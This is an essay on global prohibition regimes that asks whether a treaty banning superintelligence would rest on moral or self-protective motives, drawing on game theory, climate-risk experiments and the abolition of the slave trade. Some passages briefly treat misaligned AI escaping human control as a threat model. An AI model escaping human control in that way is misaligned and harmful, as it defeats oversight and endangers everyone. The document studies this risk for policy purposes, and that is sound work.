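# Self-protective and moral prohibitions, and which kind a ban on superintelligence would be

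## What a global prohibition is and the two motives behind it

A global prohibition regime is a set of international rules and national criminal laws by which most states forbid an activity everywhere. Nadelmann (1990) coined the term in *Global prohibition regimes* for the norms against piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, the hijacking of aircraft and the killing of endangered animals. For example, a forger who prints another country's banknotes commits a crime in most of the world, regardless of the forger's nationality.

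On this definition, the norm must be part of both international law and the criminal law of individual states, and it must apply to governments as well as private persons. Police could not arrest anyone under a treaty that no state had written into its criminal code, and a state's criminal code alone stops at the border. General disapproval is not enough. Friedrichs observes in *International drug prohibition* that people in many times and places have been uneasy about narcotics, but this unease did not by itself lead to coercion. Somebody first had to specify which substances to outlaw, such as cocaine or tobacco, and which conduct, such as trafficking or consumption.

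Prohibition regimes also differ in how much they achieve. *Regulating Global Security*, a collection of studies that extends Nadelmann's concept to weapons, calls a regime strong if the activity declines significantly. In a weak regime, much of the world has laws against the activity and police to enforce them, and international bodies coordinate their efforts, but the activity continues because some states are unwilling or unable to stop it and criminal organisations thrive. The book distinguishes both from regulation, which allows the activity but sets conditions on who may take part.

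*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would ban superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Article I of the draft treaty would forbid parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to try to, and would require them to stop everyone within their jurisdiction from doing the same or doing work that materially advances toward superintelligence. Only parties could own or operate the AI chips and chip-making capacity that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and only under international supervision.

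States have banned some activities because they thought them wrong and others because they feared the consequences for themselves. The motive plausibly affects how well states obey a ban, including one on superintelligence. Testing this requires defining moral motives and obedience, and considering what else might explain why some bans work and others do not.

### Nadelmann's two inducements

Nadelmann names two principal inducements to forming and promoting these regimes. One is practical, since a state acting alone cannot suppress crimes that cross borders, and two states together usually cannot either. If a forger prints dollars in a country with no law against forging foreign money, American police cannot arrest him there. If the United States signs a treaty with that country, he can move his press next door. Each two-state treaty closes only one refuge, so a government that wants to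 stop the forging will want nearly every state to have the same law.

The weakness of national policing explains why a state that already objects to an activity would want it outlawed worldwide, but not why the state objects. A government that thinks forgery is immoral and one that only loses money from it have the same reason to seek a global rule, so we can't tell from that reason which motive a government has.

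Nadelmann's other inducement, which is closer to a motive, consists of moral and emotional factors "related to neither political nor economic advantage". These include religion, humanitarian feeling, private conscience, "fears", prejudices, paternalism, the belief that one rule should hold for everybody, and "the compulsion to proselytize". This compulsion matters a good deal for a global ban. Moral proselytism is the effort of a state or movement to make others adopt its moral rule, and without it a country's moral objection to an act would lead at most to a ban at home.

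Nadelmann attributes global prohibitions to the interests of powerful states as well as to conscience. According to *Nadelman* (2008), a reader's published notes with extracts from the article, he grants that international regimes tend to reflect the economic and political interests of the dominant states, and observes that the norms which go global typically mirror those states' own criminal laws. Andreas and Nadelmann (2008) later developed the point in their book *Policing the Globe*, arguing that generations of Western powers exported their own definitions of crime, both for political and economic gain and to promote their morals abroad. Smith's *Book Review*, from a drug-reform newsletter, highlights the book's claims that campaigners it calls "transnational moral entrepreneurs" played a key role in the bans on slavery, the international traffic in prostitution and drugs, and that since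 the Second World War the United States has largely been able to impose its criminal justice preferences on other countries.

Even a ban that began for entirely moral reasons may have spread because powerful states pressured others to join. A small state that signs under such pressure may not share the moral conviction behind the ban, and its later compliance may only show that the pressure continued. Wide compliance with a moral ban therefore doesn't prove that the complying states shared its morals.

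The reasons governments give for a ban are not a safe guide to their motives either. In *The Secret of Worldwide Drug Prohibition*, Levine (2002) argues that governments prohibit drugs partly because prohibition expands police powers, supplies campaign rhetoric and can attract foreign aid, though they do not usually say so. These benefits to the government have little to do with whether drugs are wrong or dangerous. Levine, like Nadelmann, is a critic of drug prohibition, and readers may give his argument less weight for that reason. Still, any ban could have unstated motives like these, even one whose preamble is full of moral language.

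### Three motives, and a question that separates them

Nadelmann lists "fears" beside prejudice, among the sentiments that have nothing to do with advantage, which suggests that he means fear as a passion rather than a sober estimate of danger. But he doesn't specify this in the list, which therefore groups bans that states adopt out of dread with bans they adopt out of conscience. The contrast between moral and self-protective bans is a later refinement of his scheme, and it splits his moral and emotional factors.

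The distinction matters because the two kinds of supporter want different things. A person with a moral motive supports the ban because he thinks the act is wrong, whoever gains or loses by it. A person with a self-protective motive supports it because of what the act might do to him or his country. If the danger went away, the self-protective supporter would no longer have a reason to support the ban, but the moral supporter's reason would be unchanged.

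Self-protection takes two forms, which differ in how the act affects the state that commits it. The first is fear of others' use, where the act harms its victims but may benefit the state that commits it. The second is fear of shared harm, where the act harms everyone, including that state. A government motivated by fear of others' use might be willing to commit the act itself as long as no one else did, but that position makes much less sense when the act would also harm its own country.

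One question separates all three motives: if one state breaks the ban alone, who is hurt?

A state that goes on trading slaves hurts the people it enslaves but poses no new danger to the states that gave up the trade, so their objection is moral. A state that keeps a germ weapon can use it to hurt its enemies and perhaps win a war, so other states object because they fear the weapon will be used against them. If a state goes on making a gas that destroys the ozone layer, it hurts everyone, including its own citizens, and other states object because they fear that shared harm.

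The question identifies the motive that would make sense given who gets hurt, but people may support a ban for some other reason. A soldier may want germ weapons banned because he thinks it vile to fight with disease, even if his own side would win with them. To learn people's actual motives, one has to look at what they said and did, with Levine's warning in mind.

The answer also depends on what people believe about the facts. Generals who think a germ will stay on the far side of the front may support a ban because they fear others will use it. If scientists then conclude that the germ would spread back to the generals' own cities, the motive for the ban can shift to fear of shared harm, even though nobody's values have changed. For an activity that nobody has yet carried out, the classification may depend entirely on a forecast.

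Some prohibitions combine the two motives, as the one on drug trafficking does. If one state lets its drug traffickers operate freely, the people most obviously hurt are the users, many of whom buy willingly and some of whom live in countries that keep the ban. Nadelmann's list includes paternalism, the wish to protect people from their own choices, which is a moral motive on the definition above. But a government that worries about what imported heroin will do to its towns is also protecting itself. Mixed cases like this are common, and it would be surprising if a ban that nearly every state signed had only one motive.

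Shared harm does not remove all temptation either. The state that makes the gas keeps all the profit but bears only its own share of the damage, so it may still gain overall.

### Compliance and effectiveness

"Obeyed" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to compliance, where states do what a ban requires, or to effectiveness, where the forbidden activity declines because of the ban. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, argues that treaty scholars have paid too much attention to compliance, and that high compliance may even be a sign of low effectiveness.

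Raustiala's best example is whaling. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas had almost no effect on the number of whales killed. Some of the compliance may also have been fictitious, since Raustiala adds in a note that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data and may have far exceeded its quotas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise obliges many states to keep living without nuclear weapons, as they already were. And when the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their factories polluted less, which brought these states into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties without any effort. Raustiala expected those economies to recover, and a researcher who looked only at the bad years would have wrongly attributed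 the compliance to respect for law.

A treaty can work even when its parties don't comply with it. If a treaty requires every party to halve its emissions of some gas, and each makes a cut of a third that it would not otherwise have made, none of them has complied, but the treaty has worked rather well. Compliance also doesn't guarantee that a treaty works. Every government might pass the criminal laws that a drug treaty requires and enforce them in good faith, while traffickers find new routes and the trade flourishes. This is roughly what *Regulating Global Security* means by a weak regime.

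Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) stated the general problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. Other researchers had found that states generally comply with their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that future agreements could also do without much. Downs and his co-authors accepted most of the findings but rejected the conclusion. They argued that compliance is often high because of a selection effect, in which states write and join treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The good record of undemanding treaties therefore does not show that states would comply with demanding ones.

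The selection effect also complicates the comparison of motives. Suppose a state comes to think an activity is wrong, abolishes it at home, and signs a treaty against it ten years later. The state complies perfectly, but a strict test of the treaty's effectiveness would find no effect there, because the moral motive had already led the state to end the activity. Assessing whether motive matters therefore requires looking at what happened before the signing as well as after.

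A ban's survival is also a poor measure of whether the banned activity has declined. Smith reports that Andreas and Nadelmann expected the global drug ban to last despite its failures, because it keeps a "symbolic allure" as an expression of moral disapproval. If they are right, moral bans may tend to outlive their usefulness.

### Ease of enforcement as a rival explanation

If we could measure effectiveness properly and found that one kind of ban worked better than another, the difference might still not be due to motive. Nadelmann holds that a regime's success depends on how committed states are to its norms, how much they spend on it, and how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement. A ban on something that requires a large, visible factory is easier to enforce than a ban on something one person can do in a kitchen, however strongly people feel about either.

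The extracts in *Nadelman* describe four or five stages in the development of a global prohibition. At first, most societies regard the activity as legitimate under certain conditions, and states are often the main culprits. Then legal scholars, religious groups and other moral entrepreneurs redefine it as an evil. Next, they agitate for every state to make it a crime. If they succeed, criminal laws and police action spread through much of the world, coordinated by international conventions. Only some regimes reach the last stage, in which the activity survives on a small scale and in obscure places. Nadelmann writes that reaching this stage has come to depend "primarily" on the nature of the activity and its susceptibility to criminal justice measures. Both the nature of an activity and its susceptibility to these measures can change as technology changes.

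On this view, moral conviction gets a ban enacted, and ease of enforcement determines how much it achieves. In Nadelmann's account, the bans on slavery and drug trafficking both went through the early stages, and moral campaigners were prominent in both. Since the two bans share a moral motive, that motive cannot explain any large difference in how well they worked.

The comparison is weakened further because motive and ease of enforcement probably go together to some extent. Harming everyone on earth usually takes a large amount of some substance, and making that much requires factories, suppliers and customers that inspectors can find. Many of the acts that people ban on moral grounds take place in private, between people who don't want to call the police. If bans on shared harms turn out to have the better record, part of the reason may be that violations are easier to detect. This is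 a guess about tendencies, and it has exceptions. For example, an organism that spreads by itself could reach everyone from a single small laboratory.

The effect of motive is hard to separate from the effect of ease of enforcement, because governments that care more about a ban spend more on ships, inspectors and informers, which can make the banned activity look easy to police. A fair comparison would need two activities equally hard to hide and equally profitable, one banned out of moral conviction and the other out of fear. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, warns that people who look at a single domain can easily believe myths about prohibition, and drugs are the domain most people know. Looking at more cases helps, but well-matched pairs are rare.

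## What models and laboratory games predict about compliance

Historians can rarely find two bans that differ only in motive, but analysts can easily construct them in a game-theoretic model. The analyst assigns each state a gain or loss for every combination of choices and works out what self-interested states would do. The analyst can change the motive for the ban while holding fixed the profit from a violation and the difficulty of hiding it. Laboratory games put people in similar situations and have them play for real money.

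### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real technology. Two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build something dangerous. If only one builds, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10, perhaps because the rival is now the weaker power. If both build, their advantages cancel and both get 0, as they do if neither builds. The probability of a catastrophe is p whether one state builds or both do. In a catastrophe, each state loses 90 and the other gains and losses no longer count.

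A state that builds alone has a 1 − p chance of gaining 10 and a p chance of losing 90, so it expects 10 − 100p. When p is above 0.1, this is negative, so if the other state refrains, refraining is best. With other figures, the threshold for p is the lone builder's gain divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from the catastrophe.

The table gives what a state can expect from each choice at two levels of danger, one on either side of the line.

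| The state's own choice | If the other refrains | If the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain, p = 0.2 | 0 | −26 |
| Build, p = 0.2 | −10 | −18 |
| Refrain, p = 0.05 | 0 | −14 |
| Build, p = 0.05 | +5 | −4.5 |

At p = 0.2, a state does best by copying its rival. If its rival refrains, building leaves it 10 worse off than refraining. If its rival builds, building too yields −18, while refraining yields −26. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, because neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Economists call this a coordination game, and its outcome depends on trust. With these figures, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to refrain. The confidence it needs falls as the danger grows, to 11% at p = 0.5.

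At p = 0.05, each state does best by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build, and each expects to lose 4.5, though each would get 0 if neither built. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty against building would fail unless something else kept the states from building.

Fear of catastrophe no longer deters a state once its rival builds, because the state then runs the same risk whether or not it joins in. At p = 0.2, joining improves its position by 8, which is the loss of 10 that it avoids multiplied by the 80% chance that no catastrophe occurs to make that loss irrelevant. The gain would still be 8 if the loss from catastrophe were 9,000 instead of 90. This assumes that a second programme adds no danger. If each programme carried its own separate risk of 0.2, the combined risk would be 0.36. Joining would then yield −32.4 against −26 for staying out, so a state would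 refrain even if its rival were building.

If a government also thinks building is wrong, the model can represent that conviction by subtracting an amount, m, from its payoff whenever it builds. At p = 0.05, a lone builder's expected gain of 5 disappears when m reaches 5, and mutual restraint becomes stable. When m is above 9.5, the state refrains even if its rival builds, because building would yield −4.5 − m, which is worse than the −14 from refraining. Moral conviction this strong can therefore keep a state from answering a violation with its own, which fear of shared harm cannot do in the basic example unless catastrophe is certain.

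This result has three limitations. A fine or trade sanction worth 9.5 would have the same effect as conscience, so a researcher who saw only the compliance could not tell which had caused it. A government that refrains while its rival builds gets its worst possible result, which its voters or generals may not tolerate for long. Many people who think it wrong to build first would not think it wrong to build in response. If m falls to zero once the other side has built, the moral motive supports mutual restraint but does nothing to stop a race that has already begun.

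The states may also disagree about the danger. If one believes that p is 0.2 and the other that it is 0.05, the less worried state builds whatever the other does. The more worried state can foresee this and builds too, because it expects −18 from building and −26 from holding back, although it thinks it is helping to run a one-in-five risk of disaster. The ban fails because one state's estimate is below the line, even though the average of the two, 0.125, is above it. A moral cost of more than 5 in the less worried state would make mutual restraint stable again. This may be the most useful thing a moral motive can do for a ban on shared harm, since the motive doesn't depend on a forecast.

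Fear of others' use leads to a different result. Suppose the catastrophe strikes only the other state, as a weapon would. At p = 0.2, a state expects to gain 8 by building alone, and if its rival builds, it is still 8 better off building too. Building is therefore the best choice whatever the other state does, unless the catastrophe is certain. A worse catastrophe would make the resulting race more harmful without making either state less willing to build. Each state has a strong reason to want its rival bound by the ban but no reason to comply itself. Both would comply if their moral aversion to building outweighed the gain of 8. The threat of retaliation in kind might also work if the states expect to deal with each other for years, because a violator would gain 8 once and then expect to lose 18 in every later round. That threat works only if the victim can still retaliate.

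### What happens when people play for a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested the case of shared harm in the laboratory in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put people into groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability that the experimenters set at 90%, 50% or 10%.

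A fair share of the target was €20. At 90% risk, each member of a group that shared the burden equally would keep €20, while each member of a group that paid nothing could expect only €4. At 50%, both amounts were €20, and at 10%, members of a group that paid nothing could expect €36 each. Self-interest therefore favoured reaching the target only at the highest risk. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reran the 90% version as the baseline for a study of unequal wealth, reports that most of the original groups missed the target, and that only about half reached it even at 90% risk.

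That is a poor result for people who would lose nearly everything if they failed. But the game gave them no way to announce their plans, so they could easily fail to coordinate even if all of them wanted to succeed. Later experiments let the players make non-binding proposals and pledges, which is closer to how governments negotiate.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at 10 cents and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, regardless of who had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a certain threshold, every member lost €15. The researchers varied what the players knew, with ten groups in each version:

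- When the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15, 8 of the 10 groups avoided the loss.
- When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 groups avoided it.
- When the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200, 9 groups made the loss certain, and the remaining group reduced its probability only to 93%.
- When both were uncertain, 7 groups made the loss certain, and the other 3 reduced its probability to 91%, 86% and 80%.

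So the players could handle uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be, but not about the threshold that triggered it, because that uncertainty reduces what a player gains by buying chips. If the threshold is known and the other nine members have bought 15 chips each, the last member can spend €6 to save €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip lowers the probability of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its buyer. With the 5-cent return, he gets back 20 cents for the euro he spends, although the group as a whole gets €2.

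Barrett had argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the gain from staying clear of the threshold is large enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Nobody needs to punish a violator if the violation immediately brings disaster on him. The experiment showed that this depends heavily on knowing where the threshold is.

Promises became less reliable as well. When the threshold was known, 98% of the players contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% contributed less than they had pledged. Players facing the uncertain threshold also proposed higher group targets than those who knew it, about 166 chips on average compared with 152, but they bought about half as many chips, 77 compared with 151.

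By the same reasoning, buying one more chip pays only if the range of possible thresholds is less than 15.8 chips wide. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip lowers the risk by a tenth, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth 75 cents plus the 5-cent return, which is less than it costs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with 500 students in 50 groups in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With a range of 145 to 155, 4 of the 10 groups avoided the loss for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. No group avoided it with a range of 140 to 160 or 135 to 165. The share of players who kept their pledges fell from 98% at a known threshold to 80%, 55%, 46% and 18% as the range widened.

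Behaviour changed just where the theory predicted, which is impressive. But the second experiment may not be entirely separate from the first. Its results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups, which leaves the three intermediate ranges as the new evidence.

A later experiment in Australia had a similar but milder result. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 40 groups of six play a ten-round game. Each player began with $40 and would lose 90% of what remained if the group missed its target. Of the groups that knew in advance that the target was $120, 90% reached it, but only 30% of those that knew just that it lay between $0 and $240 paid that much. Other groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed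 the range. The share of groups that paid at least $120 rose to 70% when the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, but only to 40% when the warning was vaguer.

With ten groups in each version, the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant, although the groups that received the narrow warning paid significantly more in the second half of the game. Only 20% of them reached the $132, or $22 each, that would have made them completely safe. The groups that had no warning paid $101 on average, against $119 for groups that knew the target, which is a smaller drop than "collapse", a word this literature often uses, would suggest. An earlier experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, with the same two versions of the game, had produced almost the same totals in euros. When the range started at zero, the best plan for the group as a whole was to pay about $107 and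 accept some risk, so groups that fell short of $120 may still have been cooperating.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication improved results in a collective-risk game, even in culturally mixed groups. It encouraged players who were already willing to pay but did not change how free riders behaved. The review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* finds that cooperation falls when players don't know the threshold. Results are mixed on whether it falls further when they don't know the odds either. Governments facing a new technology usually know neither the threshold nor the odds.

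None of these experiments set out to measure moral motives, but Barrett and Dannenberg's gives some evidence of them. Under the widest uncertainty, self-interested players should have bought nothing, but in the version with a fixed loss, 36% of players bought exactly ten chips, the full cheap supply. Even if all ten students in a group had done this, they would have had only 100 chips, and disaster would still have been certain. The purchases did bring small benefits to everyone else, at a net cost of 50 cents to each buyer. Some players also bought expensive chips, but only 2 of the 100 bought all 20, as every member would have had to do to make the group completely safe. If those who stopped at ten were following their conscience, it was worth at least 50 cents to them but not the several euros that safety required. In the terms of the worked example, their m was positive but too small.

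### From students to states

The stakes in these games were low. A player in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could lose at most about €15 to €20 in the catastrophe, and the design ensured that nobody left with less money than they brought. The average payment in the Australian experiment was $20.15, including a $10 attendance fee. A minister making decisions for a country might be more careful than a student playing for these sums, or less careful because the money and lives at risk are mostly other people's.

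The percentages are therefore weak evidence about states, and they don't show that a ban on a shared harm with a known threshold would succeed nine times in ten. The direction of the effects might carry over, because the games changed the incentives while drawing players from the same population. If students cooperated on one side of the dividing line and became unreliable on the other, the difference came from the incentives and not from their characters. States that calculate at all should respond to those incentives in the same direction.

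Compliance could also be easier for governments than for the students, because governments deal with each other for decades, can inspect one another's factories and can punish violators, none of which the students could do. But governments also have to satisfy people at home. Some researchers have tried to include this domestic pressure in laboratory games. Milinski's *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* describes a design in which 18 players form six "countries" of three, though this is still much simpler than a real country with a parliament.

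A more serious problem is that players in a threshold game had to contribute, so a generous member could in principle make up for a mean one. Under a ban, nobody can make up for a state that builds superintelligence. The closest parallel in the experiments is the two groups that failed in Barrett and Dannenberg's known-threshold version. In each, one student contributed far less than he or she had pledged, and everyone lost. These two groups failed even though compliance was excellent overall, with only two of 200 players in the known-threshold versions substantially breaking their promises.

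The finding about thresholds still seems relevant to AI. Developers increase the abilities of AI systems step by step, and nobody knows at which step a system would escape human control. If everyone knew the exact point, each state would have a strong reason to stop just before it. When the point could be almost anywhere, each step adds only a little danger and brings a definite advantage, like the euro that a player keeps by not buying one more chip. A treaty could substitute an artificial threshold, such as a limit on computing power. This would give states a definite limit to comply with, but crossing it would not by itself cause disaster, so the parties would have to punish violations.

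### Models of an AI race

Several researchers have applied this reasoning to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) summarises a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that closely resembles the worked example. The race begins as a prisoner's dilemma. Once the harm from a misaligned AGI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) outweighs the advantage of being first, the race becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable.

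*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, calculates how bad a catastrophe from racing would have to be, relative to the value of a safe victory, before pausing is in a state's interest. In its model, each of two states chooses to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely.

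The paper's formulas give two thresholds for a contest between equally capable states in which the winner gets everything and a small lead in capability matters a lot. When the harm from a disaster exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses. The harm must exceed about 8.9 times that value before a state does best to pause even if its rival races. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause, as it did at p = 0.2 in the worked example.

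When states are unequal, the leader can end up pausing while the laggard races, a situation that the worked example doesn't contain. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. By the same formulas, the leader prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe would be about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until the catastrophe would be about 3.6 times as bad. Between these two levels, the leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to win. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it suggests that the weaker power may be harder to bring into a ban.

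The "pause" in this model is temporary, however. When both states pause, one of them still eventually wins the prize safely. A state that gave up superintelligence altogether would also give up the prize, so it is uncertain how far the model supports a treaty that would forbid superintelligence outright.

Tan is much more pessimistic, concluding that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. In his model, the game ends when the first state deploys AGI. If the AGI is safe, that state takes nearly all of its value. If it isn't, leader and follower suffer the same ruin. The expected ruin is therefore the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice. The result is a "suicide region", a range of values for AGI within which a state will deploy it even though it expects to lose by doing so. This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

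He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of devastating retaliation gives it a good reason to wait. In his AGI race, waiting offers no protection, because the rival's failure would destroy both.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rival will build. Tan says he takes the race to be already under way, whereas the RAND researchers consider states that can still choose whether to start one. His model therefore covers only the right-hand column of the table above. If each state would hold back as long as the other did, neither has a reason to enter the suicide region, and the question is again whether each trusts the other to hold back.

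The other assumption is that the follower's restraint does not reduce the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint reduces it slightly. When two equal states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18% chance of winning safely, and the overall risk falls to about 12%. If the loss from a catastrophe is large enough, this three-point reduction outweighs any prize. The disagreement between the two papers is thus partly about whether two reckless programmes are more dangerous than one. They probably are, since the loser of a race might continue and make its own mistake later. Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves this possibility out.

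Differences of belief make matters worse in these models too. Tan shows that if a state thinks its own safety measures are better than its rival's, the catastrophe no longer cancels out and becomes a reason to hurry, which he calls the "saviour premium". If a government believes that its own system would cause a disaster with probability 0.05 and its rival's with probability 0.2, and the loss is 90, then getting there first is worth an extra 13.5 to it, on top of any prize. The more it dreads the catastrophe, the faster it races. This is a moral argument of a sort, because the government believes that it is protecting the world. But only an objection to building itself works like m, and a moral concern about who builds can have the opposite effect.

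Roussel and colleagues assume that both states face the same known cost, and they leave unequal beliefs for future work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss unequal beliefs without a formal model in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors judge the same risk differently and the least cautious one decides the outcome for everyone. The states that believed in 0.2 and 0.05 had the same problem, and having more states makes it more likely that one of them will be an optimist.

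Compliance depends as much on how much the winner of the race would gain as on how bad a catastrophe would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it isn't obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and that racing is therefore in nobody's interest. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. Tan's formulas imply that there would be no reason to rush if the follower received half the benefits of a safe AGI. An agreement to share the benefits could therefore help a ban where fear of shared harm fails to secure compliance.

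The prospect of defeat can also make a state either more or less likely to comply. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state that considers being overpowered by its rival as bad as a nuclear war or a takeover by misaligned AI. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic in its discussion of limitations, since states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by machines. If defeat is less bad than the model assumes, a state is more willing to enter a race it might lose and more tempted to break the agreement, especially when the probability of catastrophe is low. In the worked example, by contrast, a milder defeat makes racing less tempting, because a state races only to avoid being left behind.

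If trust decides the outcome, what states believe about each other may matter more than any of these quantities. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but they think it might feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that it is. Their argument fits the coordination game well, but it does not independently confirm the others, because Dung is an author of all three papers that find restraint to be in a state's interest. Two of Roussel's co-authors are from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Readers can check the mathematics, but the results of all these models depend heavily on their assumptions, and authors sympathetic to a prohibition may choose assumptions that favour it.

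Neither Tan nor Roussel and colleagues include a moral cost of building, but it is simple to add one to the latter's formulas. If the two equal states from before think the catastrophe would be exactly as bad as a safe victory would be good, self-interest alone leads both to race. A moral cost worth about 7% of a safe victory is then enough to make a mutual pause stable, and one worth about 22% is enough to make a state pause even if its rival races. These figures are modest compared with the worked example, where the cost had to be half of the lone builder's gain to stabilise restraint. A small moral cost may therefore be enough when fear of catastrophe has already brought states close to pausing.

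## The slave trade and drugs: bans led by moral conviction

In the worked example, a strong enough moral conviction stopped a state from building even while its rival built. Britain acted much like that state when it gave up the slave trade in 1807. At the time, British ships carried about half of the captives crossing the Atlantic. Britain spent the next sixty years trying to make other countries give up the trade too, and eventually succeeded. A century after Britain's decision, the United States led a moral campaign against opium and other drugs. Nearly every state has since joined the resulting treaties, but more people use drugs than ever.

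### What abolition cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call the British campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They count a policy as costly moral action only if the government justifies it on moral grounds, it harms on balance the wealth, lives or security of the state's own citizens, and many of those citizens know that it does some harm. The policy's strongest supporters must also bear some of the burden, because a group that put it all on others would merely have hijacked the state. Foreign aid qualifies if the recipient can spend it anywhere, but not if the recipient must spend it on the donor's exports.

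This test is narrower than the definition of a moral motive, which doesn't require a sacrifice. A government can sincerely think something is wrong and also profit from banning it, but outsiders then can't easily tell whether it is sincere, because the profit would explain the ban just as well. Requiring a sacrifice solves that problem but excludes many sincere cases.

Britain's ban on the slave trade easily qualifies as a moral one. In 1805–06, Britain's colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar with slave labour, and the West Indian crop was worth about 4% of Britain's national income. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly 25% in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210% in competing slave economies. By 1850, Britain's share of world production had fallen to 15%. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign against the trade, most of them from disease.

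Kaufmann and Pape put the economic cost at about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The items in their cost table add up to 1.95%, and the difference equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa. They may have left that entry out because the one for the slave trade already covers goods sold to slave traders. Britain spent only 0.05% of national income on the warships, diplomats and courts it used against other countries' slavers. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up while its rivals carried on, so the estimate depends on how much of that business Britain would otherwise have kept.

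So complying alone cost Britain much more than forcing others to comply. British voters tolerated the cost for decades, but the danger to them was limited. Cheap Cuban sugar could ruin a planter in Jamaica, but it posed no military threat to Britain. Parliament also passed abolition only after the Royal Navy had defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805, and Kaufmann and Pape count this improved security among the conditions that helped abolition pass.

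### The case that Britain was serving its interests

French and American observers suspected that Britain wanted to search foreign ships to control the seas. Kaufmann and Pape reject this and several other selfish explanations. Britain did acquire naval bases in West Africa, but they were thousands of miles from the sea routes that mattered to it. The bases became somewhat useful during the colonial scramble of the 1880s, which nobody could have foreseen in 1807. Some abolitionists promised that trade with Africa in other goods would grow, but it didn't.

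The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar islands were already declining and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape regard this thesis as discredited and point out that sugar production reached a new high in 1805.

A better selfish explanation is that Britain, having given up slave imports itself, wanted to deprive its competitors of them. This could explain its later pressure on Brazil and Cuba, though not the decision of 1807. West Indian planters did support the pressure for this reason. But they had lost their political influence by the late 1830s, and for most other Britons the main economic effect of ending the foreign trade would have been higher prices for tropical produce.

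The British also knew that these bans would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. When Parliament freed the slaves in the colonies in 1833, it voted £20 million to compensate their owners, and people at the time expected this to raise taxes by 4% for ten years.

Levine's warning about unstated motives also applies in reverse, because an argument from self-interest can hide a moral aim. In 1806 the British government argued that a bill against the slave trade to captured French colonies served the national interest, since Britain would probably have to return those colonies after the war and did not want to strengthen them. An opponent accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition as national interest. If that were true, Grenville answered, "I should be glad indeed, not of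 the disguise, but of the abolition."

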